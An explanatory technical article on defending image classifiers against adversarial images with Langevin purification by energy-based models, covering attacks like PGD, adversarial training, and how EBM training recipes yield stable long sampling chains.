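# Langevin purification of adversarial images with energy-based models

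## Adversarial images, energy functions and Langevin sampling

Langevin purification defends an image classifier against adversarial images, which an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong. Before an image reaches the classifier, a second neural network called an energy-based model moves it through hundreds or thousands of small, partly random steps towards images that look natural. The classifier is not changed. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, reported that this protected an ordinary classifier about as well as some of the best-known methods that train the classifier on attacked images. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, later attacked a close copy of the defence. The classifier got about 50% of the images right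 under an attack with approximate gradients and 6% under an attack with exact gradients.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for the smallest change to x that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried. In their best-known illustration, the network labelled a set of altered, unrelated photographs "ostrich", and the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

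Random noise harms a classifier far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much Gaussian noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half correctly. Optimised changes with less than a tenth of the noise's spread made it misclassify every digit. They described adversarial images as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes these images to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear function, thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output if each goes in the harmful direction.

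To test a defence one has to say what the attacker knows and what the attacker may do, and the field calls this the threat model. The tests that matter here assume a white-box attacker, who has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients. If the defence processes the image first, the attacker knows that procedure too, though not the random numbers it will draw. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the attacker's power as a set S of allowed changes around each image. Two such sets dominate the literature on small images:

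- Under the ℓ∞ limit, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε = 8/255. Pixel values usually come in 256 steps, so this means 8 steps up or down, or about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1.
- Under the ℓ2 limit, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) may not exceed ε = 0.5. The attacker can spend this on a few pixels or spread it thinly. Over the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image, an even spread comes to about 2.3 steps each.

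An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed has an ℓ2 norm of 1.7, so attacks limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 are usually easier to defend against.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in S and repeats one update:

x_{i+1} = Π_S( x_i + α · sign ∇ₓL(f(x_i), y) )

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's scores move away from y. The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel value should change to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and α, often 2/255, sets how far each value moves. Π_S then moves any value that has left the allowed set back to its edge. For the ℓ2 limit, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

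Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture applies only if the attacker has the gradient of the whole system. A defence that puts a long random computation in front of the classifier makes that gradient slow to compute, and for years attackers used a faster substitute known as BPDA.

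### The test bed and the standard to beat

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The images fall into ten equally large classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The usual classifier is WRN-28-10, from Zagoruyko and Komodakis's *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), which has 28 convolutional layers, ten times as wide as those of the network it is based on. It has 36.5 million weights and misclassified 4.17% of the test images in their tests.

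A defended classifier is evaluated by its natural accuracy, the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly with the defence in place, and its robust accuracy, the share of attacked images it classifies correctly. Hill and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 in the ordinary way. Without a defence, its accuracy was 95.3% on unaltered images and 0% under PGD at 8/255. Du and colleagues used the same design but tested on only 510 images, because a single attack on a long purification procedure can take days. With so few images, the standard error is about two percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

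Any defence has to stand comparison with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images instead of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst allowed change δ for each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ on the altered images. Their wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after normal training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

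Those figures have improved a great deal. The leaderboard *RobustBench* ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is slightly harder to withstand than PGD alone. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 93.6% natural and 75.28% robust accuracy. Across the 98 models in that category, natural accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of the same or a similar network after normal training.

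Adversarial training also takes much more computation than normal training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one, and they trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images. They also estimated that people would classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly one in ten no longer looks like its label. The human study behind that estimate was small, but it suggests that models should not be expected to reach 100% accuracy on these images.

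### Energy in place of probability

An energy-based model (EBM) is a network U that takes an image and returns a single number, the energy. It defines a probability density over all images:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−U(x)) dx

Images with lower energy are more probable. If one image has an energy 1 lower than another, it is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. The constant Z is the sum of exp(−U) over every possible image, and dividing by it makes the total probability one.

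Nobody can compute Z for a model of this kind, because the integral runs over 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image. Even a grid with only two brightness levels per value would take 2^3072, or about 10^925, evaluations of the network, and a convolutional network has no formula that would shorten the sum. The model is still usable because Z does not depend on x. The log density is log p(x) = −U(x) − log Z, so its gradient with respect to the image is −∇U(x). This gradient gives the direction in which the image becomes more probable, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through U. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, note that Z is "never used explicitly", since the energy is enough for sampling. Training also avoids computing Z, by lowering the energy of real images and raising the energy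 of images sampled from the model.

### The Langevin step

Sampling from the model means producing images at random so that each kind turns up as often as p prescribes. The usual tool is the Langevin step, repeated many times:

x becomes x − (τ²/2)∇U(x) + τz

The gradient term moves the image slightly towards lower energy. The noise term adds a new random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ; z is that number scaled to standard deviation 1. Hill and colleagues used τ = 0.01.

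With the gradient term alone, the image would slide into the nearest dip in the energy and stay there, and with the noise term alone it would drift into static. The two terms stay in proportion because the gradient term scales with τ² and the noise term with τ. Steady downhill movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows only with its square root, so over 1/τ² steps the size of both movements is roughly independent of τ.

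In one dimension, let U(x) = x²/2, so that p is a bell curve with variance 1. Each step multiplies x by (1 − τ²/2) and adds noise of variance τ². From any starting point, the chain's distribution approaches a steady state, where the shrinkage and the noise balance. Its variance is 1/(1 − τ²/4), which is 1.000025 for τ = 0.01, so the steady state is almost exactly p. The small error comes from taking steps of finite size, and it grows where the energy curves sharply. The Metropolis–Hastings correction, an accept-or-reject test at each step, would remove the error, but most people who work with these models leave it out because τ is small.

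For images, the balance between the energy gradient and the noise depends on the network as well as on τ. Nijkamp and colleagues note that a very large gradient outweighs the noise, so sampling becomes plain gradient descent, while a very small one leaves only a random walk. It is hard to train a network to learn a gradient of the right size.

### From sampling to purification

Purification starts this sampler from the submitted image, which may or may not have been attacked, rather than from the noise used to generate new images. After K steps, the defender passes the result to the classifier. Because the steps are random, chains from the same image end in different places, so in practice the defender runs many and averages the classifier's scores.

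The reasoning behind Langevin purification goes back to the "pockets" described by Szegedy and colleagues. If adversarial images are improbable deviations from natural ones, a model of natural images should give them higher energy, and sampling should move them back to where natural images lie. Hill and colleagues compared energies and found that attacked images tended to have "marginally higher energy" than natural ones, which supports the idea only weakly. Such a small gap would make energy a poor way to detect attacks, and it is hard to see how it could be enough on its own for sampling to undo one.

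The noise probably matters as much. Without the gradient, a thousand steps at τ = 0.01 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 to each pixel value, about ten times the 0.03 by which an ℓ∞ attacker may change it. An attack is a precise pattern, so this much noise has a fair chance of breaking it up while the gradient keeps the image looking like a photograph.

Adversarial training produces a new classifier, which has to replace any ordinary one already in use, whereas a purifier processes images before they reach the existing classifier and leaves its weights unchanged. The energy-based model learns from images without labels, so one purifier could in principle serve several classifiers with different tasks, as Hill and colleagues argued. It also never trains on attacks, while an adversarially trained network is trained against one particular kind, typically ℓ∞ changes up to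 8/255. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) identifies adversarial training and purification as the sources of the strongest widely adopted results. It contrasts the computation adversarial training needs to generate attacks throughout training with the computation purification needs for repeated denoising at every prediction.

Hill and colleagues observed that earlier methods of cleaning images before classification, when strong enough to remove an attack, also ruined the accuracy of a classifier trained only on natural images. Other researchers often responded by retraining the classifier on transformed images, which gave up the main advantage of cleaning images first.

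Langevin sampling has the same problem to a greater degree. Its steady state does not depend on the starting image, so a chain that runs for long enough is certain to erase both the attack and the original content of the picture. A horse may become a ship, and on a test set with ten equally large classes, a classifier would label such samples correctly 10% of the time. With no steps, the attack remains and the undefended network scores 0%. The defence can work only if the chain removes the attack well before it removes the features that identify the image's class.

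## How energy-based models are trained, and why the training goes wrong

A defence chain moves a photograph along the energy gradient for a thousand steps or more, so the energy function has to be reliable over the whole chain. Most energy-based models are reliable only over much shorter chains. Their samples look realistic after the number of steps used in training, often about 100, but become garish and unnatural if the chain continues. This problem comes from the samples used in training.

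### The gradient of the likelihood

Training adjusts the network's weights θ so that real images become more probable. Let q stand for the distribution of real images. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average of −log p(x) over q. Since −log p(x) = U(x) + log Z, the loss is

L(θ) = E_q[U(x)] + log Z(θ)

where E_q denotes the average over real images. A batch of training images gives a good estimate of the first term. The second contains the constant Z, but training needs only its derivative:

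∂ log Z / ∂θ = (1/Z) ∫ −(∂U/∂θ) exp(−U(x)) dx = −E_p[∂U/∂θ]

The factor exp(−U)/Z is the model's own density p, so the integral is an average over images sampled from the model. The whole gradient is therefore

∂L/∂θ = E_q[∂U/∂θ] − E_p[∂U/∂θ]

A training step moves the weights against this gradient, which lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the model's samples. If the samples have the same distribution as the real images, the two averages cancel and the weights don't change.

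The simplest case has one weight, J. If U(x) = Jx²/2, then p is a bell curve with variance 1/J. Since ∂U/∂J = x²/2, the gradient is half the difference between the mean squares of the data and the samples. If the samples spread too widely, training raises J and the curve narrows. Training stops changing J when the two mean squares agree.

### Where the samples come from

There is no formula for drawing images from p, so training samples them with Langevin chains, a type of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. Each update changes U, so the next one needs new samples. A chain of K steps takes K forward and backward passes through the network, while the real images take one. With 100 steps, sampling accounts for nearly all of the computation.

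A chain yields fair samples only once it is close to its steady state, and for images that can take far longer than is practical at each update. Researchers therefore stop after tens or hundreds of steps and treat the result as a fair sample. This biases the gradient, and *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers* (2025) still describes such estimates as biased. The size of the bias depends a good deal on where the chains start.

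Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts the sampling chains from the training images in the current batch. A well-trained model's samples should resemble real images, so these chains would start close to their steady state. Early in training, however, the chains start far from their steady state because the model's typical samples look nothing like the data.

A persistent bank stores the chains' last images and continues from them at the next update. The weights change little between updates, so a stored image accumulates many more steps than are run in any one update. Most users also replace a few stored images each time with fresh ones, often plain noise, which is called rejuvenation. *EBM Life Cycle* (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) found that rejuvenating with noise makes the gradient erratic, because the batch mixes half-formed images of high energy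 with finished ones of low energy. It also found that without rejuvenation, images get stuck and carry their defects through many updates.

The chains can also start from images made by a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images and learns to imitate the chains' results. These starting images are already close to realistic. But when Hill and colleagues tried this, the generator's images were nearly identical, and short chains could not add the missing variety. Learning failed unless they added batch normalisation, a standard stabilising layer, to the generator.

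The last option is to start the chains from fresh noise at every update. This starting point is the furthest from the steady state, and most researchers had assumed that a network could not learn anything useful from short chains started there.

Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, compared three of these starts on an older, simpler type of energy-based model with one layer of hidden units. They trained one machine per start on handwritten digits, with ten sampling steps per update, and then sampled from each for up to 100,000 steps, starting from random pixels. The machine trained from data starts never produced a digit, although it gave the training set a higher likelihood than the noise-start machine did. The machine trained with the persistent bank produced proper digits, but only after very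 long sampling. The noise-start machine produced convincing digits after ten steps, the same number used in training, but later produced far too many 1s. Neither the likelihood nor the look of the early samples would have shown which machine had learned the right distribution.

### Expansion and contraction

In *On the Anatomy*, Nijkamp and colleagues describe each training update along two axes. The first is the energy gap

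d = (average energy of the real images) − (average energy of the chains' samples)

When d is negative, the real images have lower energy than the chains' images, and the update is an expansion. When d is positive, the chains have reached images with lower energy than the real ones, and the update is a contraction. The other quantity to watch is v, the average length of the energy gradient along a chain.

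Expansion updates tend to increase v because the energy already slopes down from the samples to the data, and the update steepens that slope. The next chains then travel further downhill and may end below the energy of the data, which makes the next update a contraction. The contraction flattens the slope, so the following chains travel less far and end at high energy again. Nijkamp and colleagues found this alternation in the records of a training run, where d and v rose together within an update and a high value of either tended to give way to a low one within about four batches. They attribute the stability of the training to this oscillation.

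Training fails when the oscillation stops. If expansion continues for many updates in a row, v grows without limit, the energy of real images goes to minus infinity, and the energy of the samples goes to plus infinity. Wasserstein GANs, which train a generator against a network that scores its images, tend to fail in the same way, and their designers limit how steep the scoring network can become.

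A long run of contractions has the opposite result. The gradient shrinks to zero and the network ends up assigning every image the same energy, U(x) = c. Training is especially prone to this when chains start from real images and use little noise. Such chains only move downhill in energy, so they end at lower energy than the images they started from, and nearly every update is a contraction. Nijkamp and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a convolutional energy function with chains started from data, and suggested this collapse as the reason. With a persistent bank and little noise, the network learned some features before its energy became flat. Earlier groups had avoided the collapse with noise rejuvenation or an extra Gaussian term in the energy, apparently without recognising that these prevented it.

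Nijkamp and colleagues concluded that the usual stabilisers, such as weight penalties and normalisation layers, are unnecessary. But Du, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, tracked the same energy gap on CIFAR-10 and saw it spike until training diverged. Spectral normalisation, which restricts how strongly each layer can amplify its input, prevented this but limited image quality, and adding self-attention layers made training unstable again.

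Du and colleagues traced the problem to a term missing from the usual update, which treats the samples as fixed even though the weights also shape the chains that produced them. The exact gradient of contrastive divergence includes this term. They measured it and found that it was not negligible, contrary to earlier work. They argue that without it the network can drift towards an energy function that is hard to sample from. They estimated the term by differentiating through the last Langevin step and rewarding samples for lying far apart. With the term included, training remained stable even with self-attention and took about 20% more computation at 60 steps per update.

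The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much generated images differ from real ones in the features of an image-recognition network, and lower is better. Restoring the missing term lowered the FID from 54 to 25. The two groups used quite different networks, so both may be right. The natural oscillation seems strong enough for small, plain convolutional networks but too weak for more elaborate ones.

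### Chains that have not converged

Nijkamp and colleagues' second axis is whether the chains have converged, meaning that the samples used for the update roughly follow the model's steady-state distribution. They found that only the first axis affects whether training is stable and whether its samples look good. A researcher who sees the energy gap hovering around zero and the sample images improving therefore cannot tell whether the run is convergent.

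The difference appears only when the chains run much longer than in training. When Nijkamp and colleagues ran such long chains with earlier convolutional models, every model was non-convergent. They explain that short chains make non-convergence easier to learn than convergence. Decelle and colleagues add a reason why training may start well and go wrong later. In their machines, the number of steps needed to reach the steady state grew during training, so a fixed chain length that was sufficient at first became too short.

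The clearest case is training from noise. Let R be the average distance between a noise image and a real one, K the number of steps, and r = (τ²/2)v the average distance that the gradient moves the image in one step. Suppose the gradient is too weak. After K steps the samples are still noisy and have higher energy than real images, so the update is an expansion and the gradient grows. If it is too strong, the samples overshoot to energies below those of real images, and a contraction weakens it. The two balance when the chains arrive at about the energy of real images just as their steps run out:

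r × K ≈ R

For CIFAR-10, R is roughly 42. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, uniform noise and a typical photograph differ by about 0.76 per value, which gives that Euclidean distance over 3,072 values. With 100 steps, training therefore settles on a gradient that moves the image about 0.42 per step. With 1,000 steps, a gradient of that strength would carry the chain far past the photographs, so contraction updates weaken it until each step covers about 0.042. The chain then follows much the same path in smaller steps, rather than using the additional 900 to explore other kinds of image, and depends on its starting point about as much as before.

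In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained six CIFAR-10 models with between 5 and 100 Langevin steps from noise. The average gradient fell from 7.78 at 5 steps to 0.49 at 100, and the gradient multiplied by the number of steps stayed between 38 and 49. Their published code moves the image by the full gradient at each step, so these products are distances, and they agree well with the estimate of 42.

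The paths are also nearly straight. Noise of size τ = 0.01 adds a random displacement of about 5.5 over 100 steps, which is small compared with the distance of 42. The rule r × K ≈ R breaks down only when the noise is large enough and the chain long enough for random movement to dominate. The gradient then has to balance the noise instead of moving the image a fixed distance. Nijkamp and colleagues estimate that chains started from noise on small images need about 20,000 steps to reach this point. Recipes that use less compute rely on a persistent bank.

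### What happens after the last training step

If a chain from a non-convergent model runs past its training length, the gradient is still strong enough to carry an image from noise to a photograph, and it keeps pushing the image towards lower energy. Training raises the energy only where chains end, so it has not corrected the energy in the regions beyond. Colours drift to extremes, shapes dissolve into textures, and the energy falls well below that of any real photograph, which means the model treats these images as far more probable than photographs. Nijkamp and colleagues call them oversaturated.

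Nijkamp and colleagues ran long chains with the Metropolis–Hastings correction on a dataset of flower photographs, and the images still degraded, so the fault lies in the energy function, not the step size. The images degraded even when the chains started from real photographs, which rules out a poor starting image as the cause. An independent group, Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues, trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 150 steps from noise (*Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, 2023). Image quality was best at exactly 150 sampling steps and worse with fewer or more. Du and colleagues (2020) ran 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent on an earlier persistent-bank model and got strange hues on CIFAR-10 and random textures in place of faces.

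Short chains may not be the only cause. In 2022, Hill and colleagues ran 100,000 Langevin steps on Glow, a normalizing flow that computes its likelihood exactly and trains without sampling. Its images also became oversaturated, as did those from a score-based model and a diffusion model. A model can evidently assign high likelihood to real images and still place most of its probability elsewhere.

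Nijkamp and colleagues trained networks on two toy distributions in two dimensions, where the whole learned density can be plotted and compared with the true one. Both distributions had a standard deviation of 0.15 in their narrowest direction. The non-convergent runs used 100 steps from noise with τ = 0.01, which is far too little noise for data of that width. The convergent runs used 500 steps from a persistent bank with τ = 0.125. In the non-convergent runs, the chains' end points reproduced the true distribution well, but the density defined by the energy function was concentrated in a few sharp peaks. In the convergent runs, the density itself was close to the true one. Because the runs differed in noise, chain length and starting point, the experiment does not clearly show which of these caused the difference.

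### Keeping the sampler and dropping the density

One response is to accept these problems and give up on the density. The short-run paper takes this approach, which it describes as learning "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". It trains with a fixed number of Langevin steps from noise, up to 100, then discards the density p and keeps the sampling procedure. To generate a new image, it draws noise and runs the same number of steps.

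Their defence of it rests on what the training gradient does when it reaches zero. Let s be the distribution of images after K steps from noise. Training stops when

E_s[∂U/∂θ] = E_q[∂U/∂θ]

Suppose the energy is a weighted sum of fixed features of the image, U(x) = −θ·h(x), where h might record how strongly various edge detectors respond. Then ∂U/∂θ = −h(x), and the condition is that the short-run samples have the same average features as real images. Statisticians call this moment matching, a respectable way to fit a model. The condition does not involve the steady state. The density p generally fails to match those averages and may be far too concentrated, but it serves only as a target that the chain moves towards and never reaches.

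In a full convolutional network, the features depend on the weights, so the samples match the data in whatever statistics the final network computes. This is a weaker guarantee, since many different distributions can share the same averages. A solution may also not exist when K is small, so Nijkamp and colleagues added a little noise to the training images.

The resulting generator was competitive for its time, with an FID of 23 on 64×64 images of faces, against 33 for DCGAN, a standard generative adversarial network. Its output depends closely on the starting noise, unlike that of a converged chain. Blending two noise images therefore gives a smooth transition between two faces, and one can search for the noise that reproduces a given photograph.

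Agoritsas and colleagues later proved the central claim for energy-based models in general. When training with short chains reaches its fixed point, samples match the data's statistics if they are generated with the same update rule, starting distribution and number of steps as in training. Samples from longer chains can deviate strongly from those statistics.

Their analysis of the bell curve lets one see the effect in numbers. Suppose the data have variance 1, so the correct weight is J = 1. Chains start from a wider curve with variance 4 and run for 50 steps with τ = 0.1. After K steps their variance is approximately

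4e^(−JKτ²) + (1 − e^(−JKτ²))/J

Training adjusts J until this equals 1 at K = 50, which happens at J ≈ 3.3. The samples then have the right spread, so the gradient is zero. But the steady state has variance 1/J ≈ 0.3, which a chain reaches within 500 steps. The model's variance is therefore over three times too small, for the same reason that the two-dimensional densities were too sharp.

The proof for short-run samplers gives no assurance about what purification will do to an image, because a defence chain has a different start and runs for 1,000 steps or more instead of 100. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most about 3.5. If the gradient were as strong on photographs as 100-step training makes it on the way from noise, it would move the image farther than that in ten steps, and nothing would direct the movement back towards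 the original image. The gradient also outweighs the noise, which makes the chain close to deterministic and removes most of the randomness that might break up an attack.

In 2022 Hill and colleagues also reported from experience that models with high-quality short-run samples lack the stability a defence needs. They thought, however, that a fully correct steady state might be too strict a requirement. A defence chain has to keep photographs recognisable only for as long as it runs, which in their work was at most about 2,000 steps. The classifier is unaffected if the same model would produce garish images after 50,000 steps.

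## Training models whose long chains still look like real images

Training can run at most a few hundred Langevin steps per update, while a defence chain runs for 1,000 or more. The training methods that close this gap all keep a persistent bank of samples and change the weights so slowly that steps taken under older weights remain useful. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes training as two simultaneous processes, in which the energy function moves towards the data while the samples relax towards the distribution it defines. Images from long chains stay realistic only if the samples relax fast enough to follow the changing energy function.

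### Noise that matches the data

Nijkamp and colleagues were the first to train convolutional energy functions whose long chains gave realistic images. Their procedure for 32×32 images has four steps:

1. Fill a bank with 10,000 images of pure noise.
2. At each update, draw 100 images from the bank and run 500 Langevin steps on each, with τ = 0.015 for pixel values between −1 and 1.
3. Return the results to the bank. Lower the energy of a batch of real images and raise the energy of the 100 samples.
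4. Change the weights with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight by a fixed multiple of its gradient, here 0.0005.

The noise size τ is chosen to suit the spread of the data. Along a direction in image space where real images vary with standard deviation s, the correct energy is x²/(2s²), so each Langevin step multiplies x by 1 − τ²/(2s²) and adds noise of size τ. If τ is larger than 2s, the multiplier falls below −1 and the chain diverges. If τ is much smaller than s, the chain takes about 2s²/τ² steps before its position no longer depends on where it started. The best τ is therefore about as large as it can be without the chain diverging along the narrowest direction, and Nijkamp and colleagues set it close to the standard deviation of the data along that direction. For a direction of width 0.5, this takes about 2,200 steps at τ = 0.015 and about 20,000 with a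 third of that noise.

The noise also keeps the energy from going flat, as it tends to in persistent training with too little noise. On its own, the noise from 500 steps at τ = 0.015 would perturb every pixel value with a standard deviation of 0.34 and ruin the images in the bank, so the network has to learn a gradient that pulls them back. In a convergent run, the strength of that gradient settles at a level that balances the noise. Training with the right τ but too few steps per update still gives a non-convergent model.

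A chain started from noise needs about 20,000 steps, and the bank spreads them over many updates. With 10,000 images in the bank and 100 drawn at a time, each image is drawn once every 100 updates on average. At 500 steps per draw, it collects 20,000 steps in 4,000 updates, and each update takes a fortieth of the steps it would with fresh chains. But those 20,000 steps give a sample from the current model only if the weights hardly change over the 4,000 updates, so the learning rate has to be low. Nijkamp and colleagues found that, with the other settings unchanged, higher learning rates led to non-convergent models and sufficiently low ones to convergent models.

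They tested the result on a dataset of flower photographs. Chains that started from real photographs and used the Metropolis–Hastings correction stayed realistic, unlike those of the non-convergent model. Adding non-local layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other, appeared to make the samples more realistic. The procedure required a lot of computation, so Hill and colleagues then looked for one that needed less and would work on CIFAR-10.

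### Adam first, then plain gradient descent

Most people train neural networks with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. A weight then moves by an amount comparable to the learning rate at every update, whether its gradients are large or tiny. Adam quickly teaches an energy-based model to produce realistic short-run samples, but neither Nijkamp and colleagues nor Hill and colleagues could train a convergent model with it. In 2020 Hill and colleagues combined the two optimisers, an idea they took from work on training classifiers:

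1. Fill a bank with as many noise images as there are training images, and never replace any with fresh ones.
2. At each update, run 100 Langevin steps with τ = 0.01 on a batch from the bank.
3. Add Gaussian noise of size 0.02 to the real images before comparing them with the samples.
4. Use Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the first 50,000 updates, then SGD with a rate of 0.00005 for the remaining 100,000.

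By the end of the Adam phase, short-run samples looked about as good as they ever would, but long-run samples were very unrealistic. During the SGD phase, the short-run samples barely changed, and the long-run samples gradually came to resemble them.

Neither group explains why Adam has this effect, but its rescaling of gradients is a likely cause. As the samples come to resemble the real images, the gradient shrinks until it mostly reflects random differences between batches. Adam scales these differences back up, so the energy function keeps changing. When an image comes up again after hundreds of updates, its 100 steps go toward adjusting to the new energy function. It may never reach the low-energy regions that contain garish images, so training does not correct them. Once the weights almost stop changing, each image continues over nearly the same energy function every time it comes up,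 so it drifts into those regions and the following updates raise the energy there.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the bank also has 50,000. With batches of 100, each image in the bank is drawn about 200 times during the SGD phase and goes through roughly 20,000 Langevin steps in total, the same number that Nijkamp and colleagues estimated for convergence from noise.

Hill and colleagues say their recipe takes 20% as much computation as the earlier one. Cutting the steps per update from 500 to 100 would account for all of this saving if the number of updates stayed the same. They also used a small network, with fewer than 700,000 weights, about a fiftieth as many as the classifier it protects. A Langevin step with it is 20 to 30 times faster than with two earlier energy-based models that other groups had tried as defences. This makes long chains practical after training as well.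 Running 1,500 steps on 100 images took about 13 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

The noise on the real images probably helps because it gives the data a width of at least 0.02 in every direction, so a Langevin step of 0.01 is never too large, even in the narrowest direction.

Two experiments indicate that the recipe worked. In the first, Hill and colleagues multiplied the noise by a factor η and left the trained model's gradient unchanged. The long-run samples were oversaturated when η was low and noisy when it was high. They looked realistic only in a small window around η = 1, the setting used in training, so the network had balanced its gradient against that amount of noise. In the second, they trained the same network with Adam throughout and started chains from training images. The FID rose quickly with the number of steps, while that of the two-phase model stayed fairly low, and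 only the two-phase model was useful as a defence.

The second experiment changed both the optimiser and the size of the weight changes, so it does not prove that Adam caused the problem. Two years later the same group trained stable models with Adam alone by reducing its learning rate ten-thousandfold. This suggests that stability depends on how fast the weights change, whichever optimiser is used.

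### Stable for as long as the defence needs

Hill and colleagues' two-phase model kept its images realistic for 100,000 steps or more, but their defence used chains of 1,500 steps. They call these chains "long-run", a term that later work reserves for 50,000 steps or more. To keep the model fully stable, they never rejuvenated the bank of stored images, and such a bank cannot cover a varied dataset. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a bank of 10,000 images would average ten per class.

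In 2022 Hill and colleagues therefore aimed only for stability over a chosen number of steps, K_def. They brought back rejuvenation, but with images from a pretrained, frozen generative adversarial network instead of noise. Real photographs also worked.

1. Fill the bank with generated images, 20,000 for CIFAR-10 or 10,000 for ImageNet.
2. At each update, run K = 100 Langevin steps on a batch from the bank and adjust the weights as before.
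3. When returning each image to the bank, replace it with a fresh generated one with probability p = K/K_def.
4. Train with Adam for 150,000 updates. Start at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and cut it to a tenth after 50,000, 75,000, 100,000 and 125,000 updates, ending at 10⁻⁸.

If an image is replaced with probability p after each visit, it lasts 1/p visits on average. Each visit adds K steps, so its average lifetime is K/p steps. Setting this equal to the target K_def gives p = K/K_def. For a target of 2,000 steps and 100 steps per visit, p is 0.05.

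Lifetimes vary a great deal around this average. At p = 0.05, half of the images are gone within 14 visits (1,400 steps), while about 5% last beyond 6,000 steps. The model is therefore trained on images of many ages, including some much older than any that a defence chain will produce.

The main text of the paper says that Hill and colleagues used K_def = 2,000 and p = 0.05 in practice, but the appendix's table of settings lists p = 0.025 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 only for ImageNet. At p = 0.025, a chain lasts 4,000 steps on average. The paper also gives two lengths for the CIFAR-10 defence chain, 1,500 steps in the text and 2,000 in the appendix. With either pair of values, the average training chain was at least as long as the defence chain. The margin was much wider on ImageNet, where the defence used only 200 steps.

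The learning-rate schedule matters as much as the rejuvenation. Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per update. At the final rate of 10⁻⁸, the last 25,000 updates combined can move a weight about as far as two or three updates could at the start. An image whose 2,000 steps all fall in that period has effectively come from a single chain on a fixed model. Training gets the benefit of 2,000-step chains while running only 100 steps per update.

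Hill and colleagues tested this by repeating the CIFAR-10 training with a constant learning rate. They started chains from real images and ran them for the 1,500 steps the model was supposed to handle, and the images did not stay realistic. The same happened after 100,000 steps with a model meant for much longer chains. They showed sample images without scores, but the result agrees with what Nijkamp and colleagues had found with SGD.

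This recipe produced the first energy-based defence for ImageNet, at 224×224 pixels. When chains run beyond the length the model was tuned for, its images eventually deteriorate like those of any non-convergent model. Lowering p keeps chains stable for longer, and Hill and colleagues report stable chains of at least 50,000 steps, for which the formula gives p = 0.002.

### A second bank for the true steady state

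For a model whose density is realistic as a whole, rejuvenation causes a difficulty that a low rate only reduces. A fresh image needs at least 50,000 steps, and possibly many more, before it can pass for a steady-state sample. Until then it distorts every update it takes part in. Hill and colleagues solved this by keeping new images out of the updates until they were old enough:

1. Keep a burn-in bank of 1,000 images, each with a counter, and an update bank of 10,000 to 15,000. Fill both from the fixed generator.
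2. At each update, draw a batch from each bank and run 100 Langevin steps on both.
3. Compute the weight change from the update-bank batch only.
4. Add one to the counters of the burn-in images. When a counter reaches 750, which means 75,000 steps, copy that image over a random one in the update bank and put a fresh generated image in its place with a counter of zero.

The counters start at random values, so the images do not all move across at once. New images arrive at a rate of about one for every 750 visits to the burn-in bank. The method runs twice as many Langevin steps per update as it would with a single bank, and training lasts 250,000 updates with the same decreasing learning-rate schedule.

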